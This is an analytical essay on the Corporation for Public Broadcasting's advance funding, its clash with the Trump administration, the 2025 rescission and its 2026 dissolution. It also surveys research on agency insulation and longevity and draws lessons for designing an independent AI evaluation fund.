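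In 1971 Nixon could not take back CPB's money because CPB had already received it. Advance appropriations, however, stayed with the Treasury until their fiscal year began, so a majority in Congress could cancel them by passing a law. A fund that received its money early and held it in its own account would be better protected, though a legislature might be reluctant to hand over so much money in advance.

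CPB did well at first. Its appropriations for 1976 to 1980, including a three-month gap when the government changed its financial year, came to about $590 million, compared with the $452.5 million Ford had proposed and a ceiling of $634 million. This reflected CPB's support in Congress more than the effect of advance funding, since its supporters there also set the amounts.

### Cuts that Congress agreed to

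Congress was willing to cut CPB's funding under Ronald Reagan. CPB's table of appropriations shows a 20% fall, from $172 million for 1982 to $137 million for 1983. On the two-year cycle, Congress should have voted the 1983 money before Reagan took office, and the previous administration had requested $172 million for that year too, so the lower figure probably reflects a later rescission.

Although advance funding had not prevented a sharp cut to CPB's budget, Congress then refused to make the much deeper cuts the Reagan administration wanted. The administration's requests shrank to $75 million for 1986, but Congress provided $159.5 million. By 1987 CPB was receiving $200 million.

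In 1995 the threat came from Congress. Republicans had won both houses the previous November, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, called for an end to federal funding. That did not happen, but in July 1995 a rescission law reduced the money already voted for 1996 from $312 million to $275 million, and for 1997 from $315 million to $260 million. The next two advance votes set $250 million for both 1998 and 1999, about 12% less than in 1995. CPB's claim that Congress had honoured its two-year commitment ever since 1975 is therefore fair about the practice of voting funds early, but not true of the amounts.

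By 2000 the appropriation was back to $300 million. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, held the veto throughout the fight, so CPB's survival cannot be credited to its funding arrangements alone.

### Budgets that asked for nothing

CPB's table lists an advance request of zero for every year from 2004 to 2011. Congress approved an advance each time, and the annual sum rose from $378 million to $429 million. President Trump's first budget went further and proposed ending CPB's funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Corporation for Public Broadcasting* reports a request of $30 million to close the account in fiscal year 2018, while CPB's table lists $15 million for each of 2018 and 2019.

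Trump sent that budget to Congress on 23 May 2017. Eighteen days earlier he had signed the 2017 appropriations law, which included CPB's $445 million for 2019 under the two-year cycle. The 2018 money was also already in law, so Congress would have had to pass a rescission to carry out his request. It did not, although his own party controlled both houses. The administration repeated its request to close CPB in later budgets, but Congress kept voting $445 million a year and then $465 million for 2022. In July 2020 the House approved $515 million for 2023, which CPB (2020) announced with thanks for "strong bipartisan funding support".

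CPB's table gives the longer pattern, in millions of dollars and without any adjustment for inflation:

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Appropriation | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 9.0 | 5.0 | First appropriation |
| 1973 | 45.0 | 35.0 | Nixon's veto |
| 1980 | 120.0 | 152.0 | Last year of the 1975 authorisation |
| 1983 | 172.0 | 137.0 | Early-1980s cuts |
| 1986 | 75.0 | 159.5 | Reagan's lowest request |
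| 1995 | 275.0 | 285.6 | Peak before the Gingrich cuts |
| 1998 | 296.4 | 250.0 | Low point after them |
| 2006 | 0 | 396.0 | No advance requested |
| 2018 | 15.0 | 445.0 | First Trump closing-down budget |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 445.0 | Repeated closing-down request |
| 2024 | 475.0 | 525.0 | Highest sum to that date |

CPB received about $445 million a year from 2014 to 2021. Because prices rose throughout, its funding slowly fell in real terms. This cut required no vote against public broadcasting and attracted much less attention than a proposal to abolish CPB.

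Presidents who wanted CPB to have less money mostly failed, but CPB suffered when Congress agreed with them. CPB's history cannot show how much the advance appropriation alone protected it, because from the late 1970s CPB also had popular children's programmes and a formula that sent money to stations across the country. The nearest comparison is 1971, when CPB had no advance appropriation and Nixon's advisers still judged abolition impossible because of *Sesame Street* and the stations. That suggests that political support protected CPB more than the advance appropriation did. If so, CPB's safety depended on that support, and its funding arrangements could not replace it.

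CPB's advance funding showed signs of weakening before 2025. In July 2023 a House subcommittee produced a bill with no advance for 2026 and no money for the interconnection system, a cut that CPB (2023) put at $60 million. Congress restored the advance in March 2024, and CPB (2024) said it was "especially grateful". In July 2024 the House Appropriations Committee's report on the next year's bill called for an end to advance appropriations for CPB.

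## How CPB ended, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. By late July his administration had tried to dismiss most of CPB's directors, ordered CPB to stop funding PBS and National Public Radio (NPR), and persuaded Congress to cancel CPB's money. These efforts overlapped:

| Date | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | A White House official tells CPB's leaders that she dislikes NPR, and the board drops an NPR contract the next day | Grants, through an implied threat to money |
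| 28 April | The White House e-mails dismissals to three of CPB's five directors | Board |
| 29 April | Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), asks to place staff at CPB | Management |
| 1 May | Trump orders CPB to stop funding NPR and PBS | Grants |
| 3 June | Trump asks Congress to cancel two years of CPB's money | Money |
| 15 July | The administration sues to remove the three directors | Board |
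| 24 July | Trump signs the law cancelling the money | Money |
| 28 February 2026 | CPB's dissolution takes effect | None: the board's own decision |

### The satellite contract

NPR produces radio programmes and licenses them to local stations. Since 1985 it has also run the Public Radio Satellite System, which carries programmes from NPR and other producers to 379 stations. CPB paid for the system under a series of contracts. The system was the closest parallel to evaluation infrastructure of everything CPB funded, because competing organisations all relied on it and it had no editorial line.

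The fullest account of what happened to the contract is Michigan Public's *Judge sets trial over whether CPB pulled back from NPR* (2025). An NPR journalist wrote it while NPR was suing CPB, but it draws largely on sworn testimony and CPB's internal e-mails. On 2 April 2025 CPB's board authorised its staff to settle the details of a new three-year contract with NPR, worth about $36 million. CPB had heard rumours of a coming executive order, and one of its executives urged NPR not to delay the deal over minor points.

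On 3 April Katie Sullivan, a White House budget official, met CPB's chair, Ruby Calvert, and two senior executives. She told them of her "intense dislike for NPR", but said nobody should want to lose the good along with the bad. On 4 April CPB's board reversed itself and decided that an organisation separate from NPR must run the satellite system.

Sullivan is not reported to have mentioned the contract or made an open threat. But her listeners could easily conclude that CPB was the baby and NPR the bath water. The 1967 ban on federal control is very hard to apply to a remark like that.

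CPB's staff had trouble explaining the new policy even to each other. On 13 April the chief of staff wrote to colleagues that "the 'because' statement" was missing. Carl Forti, a Republican consultant whom CPB had recently hired, advised it to stress that it had already addressed the administration's concerns, partly by withholding the satellite money from NPR. CPB's chief lobbyist approved the memo, but officials were uncomfortable saying this in public.

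NPR refused to give up the system, and it bid for the new contract. In September CPB awarded $57.9 million over five years to Public Media Infrastructure, a new consortium of public media organisations, and NPR asked a federal court to intervene.

CPB denied that it had given in to pressure. *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Prevails in Litigation Brought by NPR* (2025) notes that independent consultants had recommended a separate distribution body in September 2024, before Trump's election. Deloitte later judged the consortium's bid better than NPR's in many respects. CPB also kept paying NPR for other work, including $600,000 on the day Trump ordered it to stop.

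These points are reasonable, and they suggest CPB had a case for changing how the system was run. But the consultants' advice was more than six months old when the board approved the NPR contract, so it doesn't explain why the board changed its mind two days later. CPB's published timeline gives no exact date for the board's April decision, which makes the reversal hard to notice.

Judge Randolph Moss kept returning to those two days. He told CPB's lawyers that he had heard no real explanation "other than the political climate" and a desire to earn "brownie points", but also said that CPB was "understandably trying to survive". *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) records his preliminary view that NPR had made "a very substantial showing". He never gave a final ruling because the two sides settled on 17 November, two weeks before the trial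 was due.

Under the settlement, CPB agreed to pay NPR about $36 million to run the satellite system, and the consortium kept its own grant, so CPB committed about $94 million in total to the two rivals. Both sides agreed that Trump's order was unconstitutional (Kunzelman, *NPR wins $36 million in settlement with Corporation for Public Broadcasting*, 2025). CPB admitted no wrongdoing (Michigan Public, *CPB agrees to revive a $36 million deal with NPR*, 2025).

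The reversal was probably anticipatory compliance, made easier by an existing, respectable policy argument. If an evaluator's findings annoyed the White House, an AI evaluation fund could similarly move a secure computing contract from that evaluator to another organization and cite a plausible technical reason, without changing any published result. The evidence about CPB came out only because NPR sued and obtained internal documents, and a small evaluator might be unable or afraid to sue.

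The concession did not save CPB either. Within four weeks of the board's reversal, the White House had moved against the board itself.

### Dismissals that did not take hold

On 28 April the deputy director of the White House personnel office e-mailed three directors, Laura Ross, Thomas Rothman and Diane Kaplan, telling them their positions were "terminated effective immediately". The two-sentence message gave neither a reason nor a legal basis (Folkenflik, 2025, *Corporation for Public Broadcasting sues Trump in fight for control*). President Biden had appointed Rothman and Kaplan. Trump had first appointed Ross, and Biden had reappointed her.

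The dismissals would have left only two directors. CPB sued the next day, arguing that two people were too few to conduct business. Fowler (2025) notes in *Trump tried to fire Corporation for Public Broadcasting board members* that a board unable to act could not carry out the President's wishes either. Moss later concluded that two directors could act, according to The Washington Times (2025).

On 29 April a DOGE staff member e-mailed the two remaining directors to discuss "getting a DOGE team assigned to the organization". CPB's general counsel refused the next day. He cited the clause in the 1967 Act that puts CPB outside the government and told DOGE that no part of the executive branch had any role in supervising CPB. The Act's plain wording let CPB quickly refuse an open request, though it had helped little against Sullivan's hint.

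CPB's private status also let its board limit the removal of directors. At a hearing in May, Moss advised the board to amend its bylaws if it wanted protection, according to the Augusta Free Press. On 15 May the directors adopted a rule that nobody, including the President, could remove a director unless two thirds of the other directors agreed. CPB was a nonprofit under District of Columbia law, which largely leaves removal to a corporation's own bylaws. A government agency could not have adopted such a rule for itself.

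On 8 June Moss declined to block the dismissals. CPB (2025) announced the same day that it read his opinion as upholding the new bylaw and that all three remained directors. Two days later all five took part in a board meeting (CPB, *Minutes Public Session Board of Directors*, 2025). On 15 July the administration sued to remove the three. Its lawyers argued that a President cannot use executive power without choosing and removing officeholders, adding that "Personnel is policy, after all" (Good Morning America, 2025).

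No court settled the dispute. Ross withdrew from CPB's lawsuit on 24 July and Rothman on 1 August, and Kaplan, the last of the three, had resigned by early January 2026. By then CPB had no future funding. CPB had therefore blocked the attempt to change its board for as long as control of the board mattered, but it had relied on a bylaw that it adopted during the dispute and that no judge had finally upheld.

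### An order about grants

On 1 May Trump issued an executive order called "Ending Taxpayer Subsidization of Biased Media". He instructed CPB's board to cancel its direct funding of NPR and PBS as far as the law allowed and to give them nothing in future. He also instructed it to stop local stations from spending CPB money on NPR or PBS membership or programmes. This would have hurt PBS badly, since stations' dues supplied 61% of its $373 million budget and direct CPB grants another 16%.

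Trump was now openly trying to direct CPB's grants. CPB's president, Patricia Harrison, openly refused, replying that CPB was "not a federal executive agency subject to the President's authority" and quoting the ban on federal control. The board resisted this formal order in May even though it had given way to an informal remark in April. It may have resisted partly because the order was so clearly vulnerable in court, and CPB was already suing the President by then.

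Federal agencies had no such independence. On 2 May the Department of Education ended a $78 million grant to CPB and PBS for children's educational programmes, and PBS laid off 22 people who worked on them. The same day the National Endowment for the Arts cancelled two grants to NPR. Moss ruled the instructions to agencies unconstitutional in March 2026, but CPB no longer existed by then.

An evaluation fund that supplemented its appropriation with contracts from government departments would be exposed in the same way. The President could stop the contracts within a day, whereas he needed Congress to rescind CPB's main appropriation.

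### How a simple majority cancelled the money

Trump asked Congress for a rescission under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Richard Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The President sends Congress a special message listing the sums he wants cancelled and his reasons. Trump's list came to $9.4 billion, mostly foreign aid, and included about $1.1 billion for CPB.
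2. The administration may withhold the listed money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. Days when either house is away for a long break do not count.
3. A member introduces a bill that contains only cuts from the President's list. If a committee has not reported the bill after 25 days, members can vote to take it out of the committee's hands.
4. The Senate debates the bill for no more than 10 hours. Senators can normally keep debating a bill until 60 of the 100 vote to stop, so a minority can block most laws. The time limit removes that obstacle, and 51 votes are enough.
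5. Both houses must pass the same text before the 45 days run out. Otherwise the administration has to release the money.

The House passed the bill on 12 June by 214 votes to 212. If one member had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. The Senate amended the bill and passed it by 51 to 48 early on 17 July, and the House accepted the changes by 216 to 213 early on 18 July (Fortune, 2025). Harrison had told her board in June that 18 July was the deadline. Trump signed the bill on 24 July.

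This procedure had rarely worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes the 2025 rescission bill as the first that a President had used the procedure to get passed since 1992. Trump had tried in 2018 with a different list of cuts, but the Senate voted 50 to 48 against taking up the bill. George W. Bush had asked Congress to cancel CPB's money in five successive budgets, but Congress kept funding it. The procedure had been available to every President from Gerald Ford onwards. It succeeded against CPB in 2025 because a President who wanted to use it had a majority in both houses willing to follow him.

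The procedure makes money easier to take away than to grant. An ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties, while the majority party can pass a rescission alone. All but two Republicans in Congress voted for the March 2025 law that included CPB's money for 2027, and four months later most of them voted to cancel that money. In *Trump Rescission Proposal Builds on Illegal Impoundments, Would Undermine Future Funding Deals*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the plan, warned about its effect on later deals. A minority has less reason to compromise on a budget if the majority can later cancel what the minority gained.

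Congress could cancel the advance appropriations because the Treasury had not yet paid them out. The *Rescissions Act of 2025* cancelled both years' money but left CPB the money it had already received for 2025 and earlier years, so CPB could still award $57.9 million to the satellite consortium in September.

CPB's managers had called the advance appropriation a "firewall" in a budget request to Congress. It forced CPB's opponents to win recorded votes in both houses, and they nearly lost one of the votes, but it gave CPB no extra time. CPB's federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, the same day it would have ended if Congress had never voted money in advance and had given it nothing for 2026.

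### The case for defunding

Supporters of the rescission made several arguments, not all of them about bias. In his executive order, Trump called government funding of news "corrosive to the appearance of journalistic independence" and outdated in a market full of "abundant, diverse, and innovative news options". The House Budget Committee had argued in 2024 that it "should not be the responsibility of the Federal Government to provide subsidies" to cultural bodies, and recommended that CPB seek private patrons. Others cited the size of the federal deficit.

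These are ordinary arguments about what a government should pay for, and insulating a corporation from political pressure doesn't answer them. Fred Friendly supported public television but opposed federal money for news in 1967. A perfectly balanced CPB would still have faced critics who thought the internet had made it unnecessary. An evaluation fund could face the same objection if private companies began to offer plenty of trustworthy testing.

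The White House argued mainly that NPR and PBS were biased. In a statement on 14 April it accused them of spreading "radical, woke propaganda disguised as 'news'". A fact sheet published with the executive order included examples, such as NPR's refusal before the 2020 election to cover a story about a laptop belonging to President Biden's son. According to the fact sheet, *PBS News Hour* had used versions of "far-right" 162 times and of "far-left" 6 times over six months, and its coverage of the 2024 Republican convention was 72% negative, while its coverage of the Democratic one was 88% positive. These figures are suggestive but hard to interpret, because they depend on what happened in those months and on who classified the coverage. The heads of NPR and PBS rejected the charge of bias.

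Even if the charge was correct, the rescission was not well targeted. NPR received only about 1% of its revenue directly from CPB, though more came through stations' fees. The rescission also removed grants to stations that carried little NPR or PBS news, and money for music licences and children's programmes. Congress could have written narrower conditions into the law, but the fast procedure let it only cancel money on the President's list. Members who disliked NPR but valued their local station could not separate the two in that bill.

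Public opinion seems to have had little effect. Rodney Benson, a professor of media at New York University, told CJR that polls still showed "widespread support" for public media and that Trump's hatred of it was out of touch. He cited no figures, and people can like public radio without wanting to subsidise it. In any case, a few Republicans in Congress held the deciding votes, and they had more reason to worry about their own party's voters than about national opinion.

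### Winding down

On 31 July the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a 2026 spending bill with no money for CPB, and House appropriators later did the same. CPB announced on 1 August that it would close. It told staff that most jobs would end on 30 September and a small team would stay until January, according to Poynter. CPB had sometimes received private donations, but never enough to keep it running.

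The effects on stations depended on how much of their income had come from CPB. According to the court record in the NPR case, CPB supplied about 6% of Colorado Public Radio's budget in 2025 and 11% of Aspen Public Radio's, but 37% of the budget of Lakeland PBS, a television station serving rural Minnesota. Lakeland had paid all its PBS dues out of its CPB grants. CJR reports that many rural and tribal stations had relied on CPB for more than half of their income.

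By February 2026 some stations had announced cuts to staff and programmes, and others planned to close, according to the Congressional Research Service. Donations had risen sharply after the rescission, though nobody knew whether the increase would last. NPR waived its satellite fees for two years. Arkansas became the first state to end its partnership with PBS. PBS and NPR kept nearly all their member stations and continued to operate on smaller budgets.

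The two organisations that Trump had attacked survived, and the greatest danger was to small stations that had little to do with the programmes he disliked. Ending an evaluation fund might well have a similar effect. A large evaluator with philanthropic money could carry on, but a university group that relied on the fund for computing would probably have to stop.

### Why the board dissolved CPB

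The Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026) reports that CPB's directors voted unanimously on 10 December 2025 to dissolve the corporation and announced the decision on 5 January 2026. They could have kept it as a shell, with a charter and a board but no money, but Harrison said they preferred dissolution to leaving CPB "defunded and vulnerable to additional attacks". Radio Ink's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Officially Votes to Disband* reports that the board also saw a legal risk in carrying on without money.

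Their fear of misuse was realistic. A shell would have kept CPB's name and its legal right to receive appropriations, and the President would have filled its board as seats fell vacant. A later Congress could then have restored the money to a board he had chosen. Josh Shepperd, a historian of public broadcasting at the University of Colorado Boulder, told CJR that the directors may have been thinking of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, whose parent agency Trump's appointees had taken over. By acting first, the directors also kept control of CPB's last grants, including $2.9 million in January to a distributor of programmes made by local stations.

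Shepperd nevertheless called the closure "catastrophic", because it removed the body through which the government could give money under the 1967 Act. He thought the board might have chosen differently if Congress had given it some assurance of future funding. Benson thought the decision made sense and hoped a later government would rebuild CPB in a form better able to resist partisan pressure.

Congress could fund a new corporation at any time without passing a new founding law, because it cancelled CPB's money but left the Public Broadcasting Act in force. The President would first have to nominate directors and the Senate confirm them, and those directors would then incorporate the new body, hire staff and find offices. One President could therefore choose the entire board at once. Dissolving the old CPB prevented a hostile President from taking it over, but would not protect its successor.

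## What political science predicts and what its statistics show

Political scientists have asked why legislators create bodies they cannot easily control, and have measured how independent those bodies are in practice and how long they last.

### Why a majority would give up control

The political scientist Terry Moe explained that a majority founding an agency often limits its own control because it expects to lose an election one day, and its opponents would then control the agency. It therefore accepts fixed terms, limits on how many board members can come from one party, and detailed statutes, which restrict its own influence now and its opponents' influence later. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) sets out this theory alongside its main rivals.

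Moe and Murray Horn, who studied how legislatures delegate their powers, both pointed out that interest groups value a policy less if they expect it to be short-lived. Suppose a fund is worth $10 million a year to its supporters. If it has a 20% chance of abolition each year, it will last five years on average and be worth about $50 million to them. If the chance is 5%, it will last 20 years and be worth about $200 million. So politicians can win much more support for a fund if they can commit their successors to keeping it.

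Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described insulation as a way for politicians to reach a deal. The House, the Senate and the President might all prefer a new policy to the existing one, yet fail to agree because each suspects that another, most likely the President, will distort it later. Detailed statutes and restrictive procedures lend credibility to a promise not to interfere. For example, members of Congress who distrust the White House might support an AI evaluation fund only if its law required open competitions for grants and prompt publication of results.

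Procedures do not always favour the people they were meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency had to invite public comments on its draft rules, and it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those Congress had meant to help.

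A public agency's opponents may also help to design it. *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (Moe, 1989) describes the structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, as "a means of political attack and defense" rather than a means of carrying out its mandate. The law creating an evaluation fund would probably also include some clauses demanded by the fund's opponents, which might make the fund less effective.

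These theories are mainly about elected politicians. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that the usual features of formal independence, such as protection from dismissal by the President, do not by themselves prevent an industry from capturing an agency. She thought designers should also consider where an agency's money comes from, whether its staff can expect jobs in the industry, and whether it can publish information that helps the public put pressure on politicians. An evaluation fund could have a board that no President can dismiss and still depend on AI companies for staff and access to models.

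### What one Congress enacts, another can repeal

The main objection to theories of insulation is that insulation can fail in the very situation it is meant for. A majority insulates an agency because it fears losing power, but if it does lose power, the new majority can repeal the insulation.

Repealing a law in the United States normally takes the approval of both houses, including 60 votes in the Senate, and the President, so a change of party does not automatically change the law. This protects an agency's structure much better than its money. The 1967 Act, for example, outlasted CPB's funding.

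Repeal is easier in a parliamentary system, where one party often controls both the government and the legislature. According to Lewis, Moe and Michael Caldwell suggested that majorities there protect policies in other ways, by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and helping the beneficiaries to organise. CPB had some of this protection because it paid stations all over the country. A fund that supported a handful of AI evaluators would have far fewer local defenders.

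Lewis argues instead that Congress often does not want to end insulated agencies. Closing an agency is difficult, so Congress tolerates one whose policies are reasonably close to what its median member wants. This is the member in the political middle, whose vote decides a close question. A President who controls an agency may push its policies too far from the middle. If Congress limits the President's influence, the agency's policies should stay closer to the middle, giving Congress less reason to close it.

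This reply is less reassuring for a fund that is also meant to be independent of Congress. Lewis argues that such a body will stay close to the wishes of the Congress that founded it, and that this still protects it because the median member's views change slowly. His evidence is voting scores from 1947 to 1996, which moved much less for Congress than for Presidents. But if the parties are far apart and majorities are small, a few lost seats can move the median a long way.

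### How independent are public broadcasters?

Law and practice can differ, so Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, measured them separately. He could not observe every editorial decision, so he used the careers of chief executives as a rough measure of independence in practice:

*I* = 1 − (*TOR* + *VUL*) / 2

*TOR* is one divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays. *VUL* is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of chief executive. If chief executives stay five years on average and one in five changes of government is followed by a change of chief executive within that period, both terms are 0.2 and the broadcaster scores 0.8.

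Hanretty used records of 266 chief executives to score 36 broadcasters, counting the Italian and French ones twice because their laws had changed. The scores ranged from 0.27 for Bulgarian television to 0.96 for Switzerland's broadcaster. The BBC scored 0.89. CPB scored 0.75, the same as the Polish and Latvian broadcasters, but it is a funder, so it fits awkwardly on the list.

He then scored legal protection from 0 to 1, using items such as how long directors serve, who appoints them, how easily they can be dismissed and how the broadcaster gets its money. His other main explanation was the size of the news market, which he measured by newspaper circulation in 1975. He reasoned that a large press gives journalists professional habits, and that politicians gain less from interfering with professionals.

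Broadcasters with more legal protection and larger news markets were more independent. Moving from the least to the most legal protection in the sample was associated with a rise of about 0.28 in the independence score, roughly the gap between South Africa's broadcaster and Japan's. Legal protection and market size, with an adjustment for inflated newspaper circulation under communism, explained just over half of the variation in independence. Party polarisation and a partisan civil service added little to the explanation. *Public service broadcasting's continued rude health* (Hanretty, 2012), a later report for the British Academy, put the effect of the news market at about twice that of the law and warned that legal guarantees may be "cheap talk".

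The finding about legal protection is suggestive but not very secure. When Hanretty tested all his explanations together, its effect shrank by about a fifth and missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.087), though he thought that version had too many variables for 36 cases. Politicians who already respect a broadcaster's independence may also be the ones who pass protective laws, in which case the laws might not be what keeps the broadcaster independent. Hanretty looked for cases in which a legislature had weakened a broadcaster's protection and found three. Australia and New Zealand seem to have done so because the licence fee no longer justified the cost of collecting it, while the Italian case was more ambiguous.

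CPB's own record shows what this measure can miss. Hanretty found only one CPB president who resigned within six months of a change of President or of party control in Congress. But three others resigned in the summer before a presidential election, including John Macy, who left after Nixon's veto in 1972. The formula counts his departure as ordinary turnover. A long-serving chief executive also raises the score, even one who stays by pleasing every government.

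These figures also do not show how much the method of funding matters. Hanretty gave a broadcaster 0 for an annual grant from parliament, 0.25 for a grant covering several years and 1 for a licence fee that rises automatically. He then averaged this score with those for all the other protections, so his regression tested the protections as a package. His ranking of funding methods was an assumption, though a reasonable one. He acknowledged that the official historian of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation disagreed, believing that the move from a licence fee to parliamentary grants had not harmed the broadcaster's independence.

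Other researchers have compared the rules in more detail. Benson and Powers (2011), in *Public Media Around the World*, described how other countries fund and protect public media. Their publisher was Free Press, an American advocacy group, and Free Press' *New Study Finds Investment in Public Media Around the World* (2011) presents their comparison of 14 democracies as a case for more federal funding. Benson, Powers and Neff, in *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, later studied 12 democracies and identified four useful arrangements:

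- funding set for several years at a time;
- a legal charter that limits partisan influence and requires diverse, high-quality programmes;
- an oversight body with staggered terms, whose members are not all chosen by the same people;
- audience councils and surveys.

CPB had money voted two years ahead, a protective charter and staggered terms for its directors. But the President nominated every director, whereas Benson and colleagues recommend dividing the power of appointment. Dividing it seems useful for an evaluation fund too, and seems to cost nothing. However, a comparison of 12 leading democracies cannot separate the effect of a rule from the effect of a country's politicians mostly leaving broadcasters alone.

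*Funding Democracy* (Neff and Pickard, 2021) covers a wider sample of 33 countries. It records whether each public media system had a licence fee or something similar, multi-year funding, a charter making it independent, a board separate from management, and an appointment process that kept the executive from choosing leaders alone. It compares these features, along with funding and audiences, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries using expert judgements and surveys. Countries with high, secure funding and strong legal protection for public media tended to have healthier democracies.

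This correlation is weak evidence on whether the safeguards work. Neff and Pickard measured the health of democracy, not the conduct of broadcasters, and free media raise a country's score on the index, so part of the correlation comes from how the index is constructed. Their sample was mostly stronger democracies, and some of their audience figures dated from as early as 2007. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot show clear causes and that meeting their legal criteria does not guarantee autonomy.

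### How long American agencies last

The broadcaster studies are about capture. The best evidence on termination comes from American agencies, which are less permanent than many people assume. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual* to list 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them (59%) had ended. He then compared agencies with and without features that limit a President's influence, allowing for differences such as size, function and whether the agency was meant to be temporary.

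Agencies insulated from political control lasted longer. Those exempt from the White House's ordinary budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20% for others. Agencies whose boards had party limits were more than twice as likely to survive that long as those without them. Fixed terms made less difference. Agencies with them had about a 35% chance, compared with 25% for those without, and the statistical evidence for this effect was weak. Boards and commissions without such protections didn't last as long as agencies with a single head.

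Lewis's equation can also give a rough forecast for different designs. The chance of surviving *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − *u*) / 1.39)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *u* is a score for the agency's features. The score starts at 2.26. Having its own line in the budget adds 0.09, creation by statute adds 0.49, fixed terms add 0.43, party limits add 1.16 and exemption from budget review adds 1.41. Government by a board subtracts 0.69. For an agency with its own budget line and no regulatory or judicial powers, this gives:

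| Design | *u* | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Office created by executive action | 2.35 | 32% |
| Office created by statute | 2.84 | 46% |
| Statutory board with fixed terms and party limits | 3.74 | 70% |
| The same board, exempt from White House budget review | 5.15 | 94% |

These are central estimates, and the last one is especially uncertain because only 23 of the agencies had party limits and only 39 were exempt from budget review. Still, the agencies that Presidents found harder to control lasted longer on average. This is evidence against the worry that politicians will abolish a body because they cannot control it, although they may do so in particular cases.

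This pattern has other possible explanations. Congress may insulate the agencies it values most and keep them for the same reason. Horn's work suggests that the politics of an activity may also determine both how Congress organises it and how long it lasts. Lewis allowed for this by comparing regulatory, commercial and judicial agencies separately from others, but he had no measure of each agency's support from the groups it served. He also assumed, without testing, that insulated agencies' policies were closer to the median member's views.

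Lewis's data fit an AI evaluation fund only loosely. He left out educational and research institutions. His list of agencies outside ordinary budget review omits CPB, though it includes the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that distributes federal money for legal aid. He also counted major reorganisations as endings, such as the merger of four narcotics agencies into the new Drug Enforcement Administration. An agency's work usually continues elsewhere after it closes, but CPB's grants stopped.

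### What raises the risk

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a revised version of the same data to study when agencies end. After removing temporary bodies and some others, they had 398 agencies, of which 227 (57%) had ended. They predicted that an agency's risk of being closed would start low, rise and then fall. In their account, politicians learn about an agency from rare events such as scandals and failures, and they wait for more evidence because closing it is expensive and hard to undo. An older theory held that the risk is highest just after an agency's creation and falls every year.

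The data broadly supported them. In their models, the risk peaked between about five and 12 years after creation. A new evaluation fund might therefore survive its first few years fairly easily and be most at risk later, when it has published enough to make enemies. The timing could differ if its first major finding embarrassed a powerful company.

An agency's risk of ending was over 60% higher when the President's party also controlled Congress, and about 60% higher when the President came from a different party than the President in office when the agency was created. On top of these effects, the risk roughly tripled if one party had controlled the whole government when the agency was created and the other party now controlled all of it. Agencies were also at greater risk under Republicans than under Democrats.

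CPB, founded by a Democratic President and Congress, was in this most dangerous position in 2025. It was also in that position from 2003 to 2006 and in 2017 and 2018, but Congress kept funding it. These conditions make termination more likely but not inevitable, which suggests that a fund needs some supporters in both parties.

Surprisingly, large budget deficits were associated with a lower risk of closure. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the short-term costs of closing an agency, including severance pay and the spending needed to win over its defenders. Those costs would probably do little to protect a grant-making fund, which has few staff to compensate and large grants to cut.

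Carpenter and Lewis counted an agency as ended only when it had legally ceased to exist, so they did not count one that survived without money. They considered such cases rare and thought that losing funding often led to formal closure. By their definition, CPB did not end when Congress cancelled its funding in July 2025. A government could disable an evaluation fund in the same way, and statistics of this kind would not count the fund as ended.

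### What CPB's record implies for the next 20 years

CPB's history also gives a simple estimate of the risk of defunding. Of the 30 Congresses that sat between 1967 and 2026, each lasting two years, one ended CPB's funding, a rate of about 3% per Congress.

One termination in 30 Congresses leaves the rate very uncertain. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 17% per Congress. If the true rate were at the bottom of this range, the chance of seeing any termination would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the top, the chance of seeing at most one would also be 2.5%.

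Twenty years is ten Congresses. If the risk *p* is the same in each of them and they are independent, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*)¹⁰:

| Risk per Congress | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 3.3% | 71% |
| 17.2% | 15% |

CPB's record is compatible with almost no risk of closure, but also with a risk high enough that such a body would probably be gone within 20 years. The record should arguably be treated as a waiting time, since the count stops when CPB loses its money. That lowers the top of the risk range to about 12% per Congress, which still leaves only a 28% chance of lasting 20 years. The central estimate of that chance, 71%, is close to the 70% that Lewis's equation gives for a statutory board with fixed terms and party limits, but both estimates are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

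The assumption of a constant, independent risk is weak. Carpenter and Lewis tested a constant risk against their data and rejected it. The risk is not independent across Congresses either, because most members return and a campaign that fails in one Congress can continue in the next, as the campaign against CPB's advance funding did.

The answers change considerably if we assume that CPB was in real danger only when Republicans held the presidency and both houses for a full Congress. That happened four times in the period, in the Congresses beginning in 2003, 2005, 2017 and 2025. One termination in four gives a risk of 25% per Congress, with an interval from about 0.6% to 81%. Under this assumption, a similar body would have a 56% chance of surviving 20 years that included two such Congresses, a 32% chance if they included four, and would be safe if they included none. The condition was chosen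 with hindsight, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a fund's survival could depend on election results that its designers cannot predict.
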